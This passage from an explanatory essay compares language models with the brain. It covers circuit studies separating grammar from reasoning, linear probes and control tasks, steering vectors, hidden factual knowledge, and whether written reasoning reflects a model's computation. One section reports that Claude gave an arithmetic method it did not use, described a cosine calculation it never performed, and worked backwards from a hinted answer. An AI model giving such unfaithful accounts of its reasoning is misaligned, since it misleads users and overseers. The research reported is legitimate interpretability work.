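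Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most. Overlap is closer than faithfulness to what brain researchers measure when they check whether two tasks activate the same tissue. But each voxel in a brain scan contains a vast number of neurons. Two grammatical tasks could use different neurons in the same voxel and look identical in a scan, so low overlap between individual edges doesn't show that the models are less orderly than the brain.

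### Sums in digits and sums in words

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, reached a firmer conclusion by studying fewer abilities in more detail. They also compared ten tasks in five models, but half of the tasks involved calculating or converting sums:

- The models calculated 2 × 1 + 3, either in digits and symbols or as "two times one plus three".
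- They converted the same sums from symbols to words or back again, without calculating anything.
- They solved school mathematics problems written in ordinary English.

The models used similar circuits to calculate in digits and in words, and these circuits performed much the same range of other tasks. The models used different circuits to calculate a sum and to spell it out, even though the input symbols were the same. The task therefore affected the circuit more than the notation did. The arithmetic circuits had little in common with those for verb agreement, pronouns and word categories, and performed those tasks poorly. This broadly held when Kisako and colleagues changed the size of the circuits.

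They also tested whether arithmetic and grammar share a way of handling structure. In one task, a model had to name the part of 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first (2 × 5). In the other, it had to pick out the main word of the innermost phrase in short sentences such as "many students study". The circuit for each task could not do the other task. The men with aphasia showed a similar split between arithmetic with brackets and reversible sentences.

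The circuit for deciding which part of a calculation comes first and the circuits for ordinary arithmetic could not fully replace each other. A person who calculates 6 + 2 × 5 has to decide to multiply first. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models may work differently, perhaps by combining memorised results and rules of thumb without a separate step for choosing the order.

The two circuit studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and colleagues also found a circuit for simple sums in one model, and its overlap with formal tasks averaged only 0.09. They reached a more doubtful conclusion mainly because they set a harder test, which was whether a single network handles all formal tasks, as the brain's language network does. Kisako and colleagues asked whether arithmetic was separate from grammar, and it could be entirely separate even if every rule of grammar had its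 own circuit.

The choice of tasks also affects how much circuits overlap. Calculating in digits and calculating in words are two versions of one ability, so their circuits should overlap. Hanna and colleagues also found an overlap of 0.43 between the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. But most of their functional tasks have little in common except that they aren't about grammar. Knowing that Paris is in France doesn't help anyone remember which box holds the apple, so there was little reason to expect a single circuit for both.

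### Forty-six tasks in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, divided reasoning more finely and used larger models. It gave 46 tasks to six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object would float, and nine tested social reasoning, such as predicting how someone would feel after winning a competition.

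They estimated the importance of each neuron, meaning each number inside the feed-forward blocks, in the way described above for edges. For each task they kept the top 0.1%, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. These sets of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks of the same kind and by 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. A computer program using only these overlaps sorted the tasks into four groups that closely matched the four kinds.

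Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons mattered by disrupting those important for one task while the model did a different task. They gave these neurons the values they would have had for a version of the problem with another answer, and repeated this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks.

| Neurons important for | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
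|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The top row provides the comparison with S.A. that Riley's essay lacked. Damage to the neurons for grammar and word meaning barely affected a trained model's arithmetic, physics and social reasoning. Damage to reasoning neurons produced the opposite case, which was so hard to find among people. When Han and colleagues read what the models wrote after losing neurons for physical reasoning, they found well-formed English but wrong conclusions. After losing language neurons, the models mostly reasoned correctly but made mistakes in grammar and word forms.

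This seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models wrote gibberish after losing their language units, but the two groups removed different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues' localizer compares sentences with nonwords, so it picks up anything that helps a model handle English, and the units it finds belong to the running list that all the later layers read. Han and colleagues compared inputs that differed in one detail, such as "key" and "keys", and measured each neuron's importance just before the answer. Their method finds neurons that help produce the right form of a word, and may miss many that help the model read the question. Models can therefore reason without the neurons that help produce verb endings, but they may still need to understand the words.

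Han and colleagues tested whether the four groups merely reflected vocabulary, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention materials. They repeated the analysis with GPT-2, which represents word meanings but could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. They also found that similarity between prompts did not fully explain the overlap between neurons.

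Some of the separation may still come from the design of the tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case, and three of the eight language tasks test agreement between determiner and noun. Tasks that are so alike would share neurons in almost any model. But this similarity can't explain all of the sharing, because mathematics and computer code look quite different and also shared many neurons.

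The "largely distinct" sets of neurons for different kinds of task still overlap by 3.0%, about sixty times the 0.05% expected of two random sets this size. The models evidently use some neurons for several kinds of thinking, though disrupting these neurons did little harm.

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's. They grouped the tasks by the brain network each was expected to use, but many of these tasks have never been tested in a scanner. Their grouping is doubtful for logic, because they put syllogisms with arithmetic and code under the multiple demand network, whereas Kean and colleagues found that harder syllogisms activated areas outside that network. If logic and arithmetic share neurons in a model, that might therefore be a difference from the brain rather than a similarity.

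Han and colleagues suggest that training separates these abilities because separation prevents interference. Predicting the end of a detective story may require logic, motives and the path of a bullet at once, and the signals for these could get mixed up if they used the same neurons. Interference could also occur during learning, when an adjustment that improves a model's arithmetic could spoil its grammar if both depended on the same connections. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Separation might also save a brain energy by keeping most of its cells quiet during any one task, but it would not save a standard transformer computation, because the model does the same amount for a token whichever neurons are active.

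### Models built in separate parts

If separation is useful, building it in might make a better model. Many developers already use a design called a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains several blocks and a small router sends each token to only some of them. They do this mainly to save computation, and do not assign blocks to specialties such as grammar or logic.

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts, then trained it further on a sequence of material meant to make the experts specialise. Each expert corresponds to a brain network, and the project's poster labels them language, logic, social and world. Removing an expert substantially reduced performance, so the model did come to depend on its separate parts. Users can also steer the model's behaviour by changing which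 experts it uses.

The evidence that such models perform better is weak. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reports that its models sometimes outperform comparable ones and otherwise match them on reasoning tests, including school mathematics problems, and on a test of similarity to human behaviour. Han and colleagues describe the same result as preserving reasoning performance while making models easier to interpret and steer, which seems the fairer summary.

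The design also can't show whether learning in separate parts from the beginning helps, because all four experts came from a model that had already learned its grammar and much of its reasoning in the ordinary way. The later training only separated those abilities. A direct test of Mahowald and colleagues' suggestion that separate mechanisms help would be to train two models from scratch on the same text with the same computing power, only one of them with separate parts, and compare their reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

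### What separation says about ability

The circuit studies count against the inference from dissociation. These networks learned from text, yet they contain neurons that matter for arithmetic or physical reasoning and hardly matter for grammar. This evidence is also more direct than a pair of patients with opposite problems. Damage to Plaut's word-reading network produced opposite problems even though the network had no separate modules, so such a pair doesn't prove that two abilities are separate. In the circuit studies, researchers can see which neurons each task uses instead of guessing from the scores.

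The same studies help explain why fluent text is weak evidence of good reasoning. If most of the neurons a model uses to keep a sentence grammatical are different from those it uses to work out whether a stone sinks, the second set can fail without affecting the grammar. A reader could then detect the failure only by noticing that the conclusion was wrong.

However, separation between language and reasoning doesn't show how good a model is at either. Researchers look for circuits in tasks that a model can already do, because otherwise there may be nothing to find. GPT-2 may have lacked separate neurons for the reasoning tasks because it could not do them, so the comparison with GPT-2 is no evidence that separation makes a model reason well.

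A model can also use similar circuits for two tasks and score quite differently on them. In the study by Kisako and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B used similar circuits for sums in digits and in words, but it got 96% of the digit sums right and 85% of the word sums. And a separate set of neurons may contain only shortcuts. One of the physical tasks in the MIT study is to predict whether something will bounce or break, such as a glass lampshade falling on tiles or a racquetball hitting a wall. A model could do well by learning that glass breaks and balls bounce, and the neurons that store these associations would look like a module for physics.

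The tasks were also short. Most circuit studies measure a model's choice of its next word or number, because the method needs a single answer to score. None of the circuits described here covers the long written reasoning that leading models now use for difficult problems, and all the models studied have public parameters. Han and colleagues leave open how separation relates to performance. To find out, researchers would need to test whether, among many models of similar size, those with more separate circuits do better on problems that shortcuts can't solve.

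## What do probes and probabilities show that a model's answers do not?

S.O. could still write in numerals how many counters he saw, but usually not in words. An examiner who accepted only words would have concluded that he couldn't count. A language model can also have an ability and still answer poorly, because it has to interpret the question and put its answer in the right form.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can study the probabilities it gives to different words as well as its answers. They can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity. Researchers use ablation and circuit analysis to find which parts of a model matter for a task, and probes to find what information those parts contain.

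### Probabilities and direct questions

One way to test whether a model has learned subject–verb agreement is to give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Another is to quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to understand a question about language and report an answer. If a model did both perfectly, the two methods would give the same probabilities.

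Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models both by reading their word probabilities directly and by asking them questions. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, judge whether an archer was more likely to release an arrow or an interview, and tell the grammatical "Every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "Every child have studied". Reading the probabilities directly generally gave scores as good as or better than asking questions. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurement.

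Some linguists had used such questions to argue that GPT-3 and ChatGPT lacked basic knowledge of language. Hu and Levy replied that a model's failure to answer a question about a sentence is not conclusive evidence that it hasn't learned the rule. They tested early models, and the largest Flan-T5 had only 3 billion parameters. Current models follow instructions much better, so the difference between the methods may now be smaller.

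Psychologists use the term "task demand" for anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a young child who can count may fail a counting test because the instructions are too long to remember. In 2024, Hu and Frank argued that task demands hide the abilities of small language models more than those of large ones. If so, a demanding test exaggerates the difference between small and large models, and an ability that seems to appear only in large models may partly be the ability to meet the task demands.

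Probabilities have drawbacks too. A next-word probability can understate the ability of a model that has learned to write out its reasoning first, as in the test of beliefs about Ed's keys. Developers may also withhold the probabilities. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for this reason, and OpenAI restricted access to the probabilities of another model two days before a conference accepted their paper.

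### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's internal activity distinguishes nouns from verbs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many sentences and record the list of numbers that one layer produces for each word.
2. Label each word as a noun or a verb.
3. Using some of the sentences, adjust the probe's weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.
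4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining sentences.

The model itself doesn't change during any of this. A linear probe calculates the probability of each label as

probabilities = softmax(A**h** + **b**)

Here **h** is the list of numbers for one word. A contains a row of weights for each label, and **b** contains a fixed adjustment for each. Multiplying A by **h** and adding **b** gives every label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

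With two labels, the formula reduces to p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where *s* is a single weighted sum. If **h** is (2, −1), the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the adjustment is −0.5, then *s* = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.88. The arithmetic is the same for a real list, which has thousands of numbers.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can be accurate even if the model has not learned the property. The internal activity for "dog" nearly always reveals that the word is "dog", so a probe with enough capacity could memorise that "dog" is a noun, "eat" is a verb, and so on through the vocabulary.

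In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, so that "dog", for example, had the same label wherever it appeared. These labels played no part in the language model's training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

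They tested it on ELMo, an early language model, using 45 parts of speech as the real labels. One of their stronger probes had an extra layer of 1,000 units between its input and output.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With an extra layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The stronger probe scored 97.3% on the real task, only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe, and it learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. We can therefore learn little about ELMo from its score. We can learn more from the linear probe, although it also memorised many of the random labels.

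Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. The first layer may have done better on parts of speech only because it made individual words easier to identify.

Control tasks don't completely isolate how much a probe can memorise, because accuracy on them also depends on the model's activity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights instead of a trained one.

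Researchers still use the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, gives the same formula for selectivity. But a control has to match the shortcut available to a particular probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to distinguish internal states linked to success from those linked to failure, taking the states from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success was more common at some positions than others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

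### Information that a model contains but may not use

A probe can show that researchers can decode information from a model's activity, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand even though the hand doesn't use that information.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited several claims about models' internals, including the claim that models contain a map of the world, using 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model phrases such as "The city of Paris" for 45 cities, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the model's activity at the city's name. For cities left out of the training, the probes accounted for roughly 43% to 68% of the variation in the coordinates. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the figure fell to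 about zero.

All 17 models therefore contain information about where cities are. But the audit didn't test whether altering this information changes the models' statements about geography, so it doesn't show that a model uses the information when asked which of two cities is further north.

To test whether a piece of information affects what a model writes, researchers can use steering. Wu and colleagues averaged a model's activity over sentences about Paris and subtracted its average activity over neutral sentences. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. They then added some of it while the model processed a neutral prompt:

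**h**′ = **h** + c‖**h**‖**d**

Here **h** is the model's usual activity, ‖**h**‖ is its size, **d** is the Paris direction scaled to a size of 1, and *c* sets the strength of the push. If the Paris direction works, it should make words such as "Eiffel" more probable relative to words about Tokyo. The Tokyo direction should do the opposite, and random directions should have neither effect.

Steering had a reliable average effect in every model tested. In one example, the Paris direction turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent. This is evidence, which the probes for the map could not provide, that the direction can influence the output. It does not prove that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use. Some of the sentences used to find the direction also contained the name "Paris", so steering may have promoted the word more than the idea. Wu and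 colleagues suggest repeating the test without the names.

Single neurons did worse. Wu and colleagues looked for the neurons that responded most selectively to a concept and forced one to stay active. The quality of the output dropped, and the concept didn't appear in it. Much of the selectivity was also an artifact of how they had chosen the neurons. In one model, a standard measure of selectivity fell from about 6 to about 2 on new examples.

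The audit also shows how the choice of measurement can create an apparent trend. Larger models seemed easier to steer in a comparison that used the directions at their raw size, which ranged from 12% to 27% of the models' usual activity with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues then scaled the push to each model, and chose the layer and strength using different concepts from those they tested. With these changes, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), which is compatible with either no trend or a moderate one.

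Even a dissociation can depend on how it is measured. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English, and ablated each set. When they chose neurons by how much changing them would affect the model's predictions, ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons reliably harmed English more in only five. When they instead chose the most active neurons, each effect appeared in seven of the nine models they tested. A very active neuron may not be an important one. Similarly, the brain's language network is active when people judge pictured events, but S.A. could judge such events without it.

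Failed experiments also need careful interpretation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that a model can contain a concept in a form that a more complex probe can read but simple steering can't reach. If researchers remove one direction and the model's behaviour stays the same, other directions may carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test".

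An effect may also be too subtle for a reader to notice. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), models wrote text while researchers steered them towards mathematical concepts, then reread it without steering. In one case, the steering raised the internal measure of the concept during rereading by 0.21 standard deviations. A judge comparing the texts called them the same 95 to 98% of the time.

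### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

S.A. understood most spoken words but could not name pictures aloud. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap in language models' knowledge of facts.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, about 1,700 questions on who married a person, made a product, released a musician's records or wrote a book. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and another model marked the answers. If a model never gave the reference answer to a question, the researchers added it to the list of that model's answers.

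They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer on the list with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The result depends on how one scores an answer. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, based only on the model's output probabilities. Their internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They defined a model as having hidden knowledge if its average K was higher with an internal score than with any external score, by a margin too large to be chance.

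For example, Gemma was asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| How the answers were scored | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 |
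| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. One perfect ranking could be luck, since a random order would put both correct answers on top one time in 15. The overall result is much stronger evidence, because the probe had the highest average K in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

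On roughly 7 to 9% of questions, depending on the exact criterion, the model never produced a correct answer, but the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. Repeatedly asking the model these questions would not reveal the knowledge that the probe detected.

The external scores also complicate Hu and Levy's advice. The probability of "True" beat the two direct measures for every model and type of question, so asking the model about an answer revealed more than measuring how likely it was to give that answer. However, the task here was checking facts rather than judging grammar. Neither method is always better, and a low score on one is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

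Hidden knowledge is of limited use to someone who asks a model a question. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Having the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list. The models contained information that they did not use in their answers, and only a classifier trained with an answer key could extract it.

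Gekhman and colleagues did not test models with more than 9 billion parameters, because the method requires a lot of computation. Gemma and Llama gave different results despite their similar size, so the 40% figure may not apply to other models. The study covers only isolated facts, so it doesn't show that models have hidden reasoning abilities.

### Good answers from unexpected representations

An ability can also show clearly in a model's answers but only weakly in its internal activity. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) studied how brains and models represent who did what to whom, which S.A. could not work out from reversible sentences.

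Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences in six groups. One group began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and included versions with swapped roles, such as the director bringing the cameraman to the equipment. Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. They did the same for several computer models, and correlated each model's similarities with the brain's. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, explains that earlier studies mostly used natural stories, in which a model can match the brain just by recognising the vocabulary. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same group, because these share most of their words.

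They also had 502 other people rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table shows the correlations for the 918 pairs.

| Source of the similarity scores | With the brain's language network | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Internal activity of five transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.047 | 0.533 |
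| Word meanings kept separate for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4's own ratings | – | 0.838 |
| People's ratings | about 0 | – |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. But when Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the same sentences, its answers agreed with people's better than any other method did. The researchers conclude that transformers don't combine grammar and word meanings into one representation of the sentence in the way the brain does, but they stress that their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles.

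Even this conclusion needs some caution. People's ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data, so the scans may be a poor guide to how similar two sentences are in meaning. The five transformers did not include GPT-4, so the study doesn't show that the same model has both good answers and weak internal similarity. The method that best matched the brain data also depended on GPT-4's ability to label who was doing what.

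Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found a similar pattern without brain scans. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event, and "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles. People judged the two descriptions of the same event to be more alike. But in all four models, including GPT-2 and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the internal activity was more alike for the two sentences with the same grammar but opposite meanings.

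Denning and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to tell from the models' activity whether two sentences gave the same people the same roles, across a wide range of constructions. They found little evidence of this information in the layers' units. But some of the attention heads in BERT, the only model they could test this way, captured it reliably regardless of grammar. A model may therefore be able to extract who saved whom when a task requires it, even if this information has little effect on its overall activity.

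Comparisons with the brain can't settle how a model does this. In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) argues that a resemblance between a model's activity and the brain's does not identify the mechanism in the model or the brain. A lack of resemblance doesn't identify it either. GPT-4 could rate the cameraman sentences much as people do even if it represents them quite differently.

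## Is the reasoning a model writes the reasoning it does?

S.A. could find a hidden rule after losing the grammar to state it. Many language models seem to need words more than he did, because they solve hard problems more reliably when they write out the steps first. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that asking models for intermediate steps improved their answers on arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbol puzzles. Developers now train models to write such steps before answering. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, Gemini 2.5 scores higher in competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science when it is allowed to write out more reasoning.

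Lupyan and colleagues compare the reasoning steps a model writes to inner speech, and note that they help on many tasks, though not all. But one explanation for the benefit depends on how a transformer computes and has little to do with language.

### What a written step adds

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token, so it does a fixed amount of computation before producing the next one. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model can't solve it in a single pass unless it has memorised the answer or found a shortcut. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researcher Andrea Gregor de Varda explains that models "needed to have more space to perform the actual computations".

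Suppose a model with 80 layers has to multiply 47 by 38. It could write that 47 × 8 = 376, that 47 × 30 = 1,410, and that the two add up to 1,786. Writing this down helps in two ways:

- It gives the model more computation. An immediate answer can depend on a chain of at most 80 layers. After 20 tokens of working, the chain can be 21 × 80 = 1,680 layers long.
- It stores intermediate results. Once the model has written 376, the number is part of the input, and all 80 layers can use it for every later token. If the model had worked out 376 in layer 60 without writing it, only the last 20 layers could use it for later tokens, because each layer takes its information from the layers below.

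Paper also gives a person doing this multiplication storage, but the person can think for longer without it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that signals in the brain can cycle through the same circuits repeatedly, whereas a language model makes a single pass. A standard language model has to produce another token to continue, so its need for written steps is weak evidence that reasoning itself requires language.

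### Problems where the steps hardly matter

If written steps supply extra computation, they should matter most for problems a model can't solve in one pass. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the written reasoning in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy changed little on five of six kinds of problem. The problems came from experiments on people and included short sums, which reasoning models nearly always get right. A model this large can probably solve many of them in one pass, so the result doesn't show that written steps are useless for a long proof.

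*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a model on proofs with and without written reasoning. With written reasoning and one attempt at each problem, the model solved 34.8% of MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. Without it, the model made several attempts at each problem and solved 36.4%, using about a quarter as many tokens in total. On ProofNet, a harder set, it solved 5.5% with written reasoning and 6.9% without. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed a proof checker, so the method is less useful when there is no way to tell which attempt is right. A formal proof is also a series of written steps, so the model did some of its work in text even without the written reasoning.

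### Do models and people spend longer on the same problems?

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of models' written reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The seven kinds of problem included arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another and applies the same change to a new grid. The researchers timed people to the millisecond. For models, they counted the tokens written before the answer, because running time depends on the computer.

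Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the comparison with two open models from OpenAI. They left out ARC because it may depend more on visual and spatial skill than on reasoning in language.

| Correlation between human time and model tokens | DeepSeek-R1 | Two GPT-OSS models |
|---|---|---|
| Among problems of the same kind | 0.57 on average | 0.24 to 0.91 |
| Among the averages for each kind of problem | 0.97 (seven kinds) | about 0.89 (six kinds) |

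A correlation of 0.57 means that the number of tokens accounts for about a third of the variation in human time. The correlation of 0.97 comes from only seven data points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to nearly 1. People also fill in the ARC grids by hand, which takes time whether or not the puzzle is hard. But the correlation is still 0.89 without ARC, which suggests that filling in grids doesn't fully explain the high figure.

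Vankov and colleagues doubt that the length of a model's written reasoning measures effort. They found that gpt-oss-120b used about as many tokens on one-digit sums as on two-digit sums, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. They suspect that the training data paired harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that models reproduce this pattern without needing the extra steps.

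Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums in more ways, such as with and without carrying, and the models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because it covers the same sums at three settings for reasoning effort, and the settings barely changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic. There were effectively about 16 comparisons, and some of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

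Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment that is better evidence against the suspicion. Researchers trained "student" models to imitate the written reasoning of "teacher" models, which had learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The students' reasoning looked much like the teachers', but its average correlation with the time humans took was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the teachers. If models acquired the human-like pattern just by copying the length of worked solutions, the students should have kept more of it.

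*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) is also less open to objections of this kind. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for some facts. The form of such a problem doesn't reveal how difficult it is, so a model can't match its effort to the difficulty simply by writing more when a problem looks complicated. Arthur still found that models' effort matched people's, and that models and people tended to make similar mistakes.

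None of this shows that models and people use the same method. De Varda and colleagues have replied to their critics that they claim only that models and people are similar in how much work different problems require, not in the steps they take to solve them.

People and models also differ in a way that the correlations don't show. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzles. People who succeeded spent about 27% longer than people who failed, perhaps because some of those who failed gave up early. The models' failed attempts contained about twice as many tokens as their successful ones, and were still longer after Wang adjusted for puzzle difficulty. They also contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful attempts of similar length.

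Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang could compare different models but not good and bad attempts by the same model. The results for problems about relations were also mixed. Still, a reader who sees a model write at great length about a visual puzzle has reason to check the answer rather than take the length as a sign of careful work.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The method a model describes can differ from the one it used. In the work that Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95 without any written working. They traced the internal activity that led to this answer and found two calculations running in parallel:

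1. One estimated the size of the total. It treated the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and produced a total somewhere near 92.
2. The other dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. Later layers combined the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, since 85 is seven away and 95 only three.

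When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the tracing showed no sign that Claude had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide.

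Claude wrote this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation can't have helped it find the answer. Steps written before an answer are sometimes more reliable. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included finding the square root of 64, which matched its written working.

Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, which was too difficult for it. It wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. In another version, they told Claude that someone had already got 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

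Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the researchers may have missed a real calculation in the first version. They have positive evidence for the version with the hint, where they traced the 0.8 back to the suggested answer. A reader who saw only the text would have found the steps for the cosine about as convincing as those for the square root.

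### Steps that are wrong or meaningless

If a model uses its written steps the way a person uses rough work, wrong steps should lead to wrong answers. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training transformers from scratch on problems that a conventional computer program can solve. Some models learned from the program's correct steps and solutions, and others from correct solutions paired with steps unrelated to the problem.

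The models trained on irrelevant steps did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The models trained on correct steps did much better than models trained only on solutions, but they sometimes reached the right solution after writing invalid steps.

The irrelevant steps can't have stored intermediate results in any ordinary sense. They may have helped because each extra token, whatever it was, gave the model another pass through its layers. If so, these models gained one benefit of writing, extra computation, without the other, readable storage. But they were specialised models trained on formal problems, and a chatbot trained on ordinary text may depend more on what its steps mean.

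The evidence from ordinary language models is mixed. *Confidence-aware pseudo-label selection and verifier training for semi-supervised LLM reasoning* reviews experiments in which researchers put worked examples into a model's prompt. In some, examples with invalid steps kept much of the benefit of valid ones, and having relevant steps in a sensible order could matter more than having valid ones. In others, irrelevant or inaccurate steps made the model perform worse. The researchers supplied these steps, so the experiments don't show directly how much a model relies on the steps it writes itself.

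De Varda told MIT News that models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. He takes this as a sign that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form that isn't language, as it does in people. The inference is plausible, but the observation doesn't establish it. A mistake in rough work doesn't make the answer wrong if the writer ignores it or corrects it later, and people leave such mistakes in their notes too.

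*Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that there is little evidence for treating the intermediate steps a model writes as a readable record of thought, and that doing so gives people false confidence. It makes an exception for tool results. If a model runs a program that returns 1,786, that number has a meaning that doesn't depend on the model.

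### Reasoning that never reaches the page

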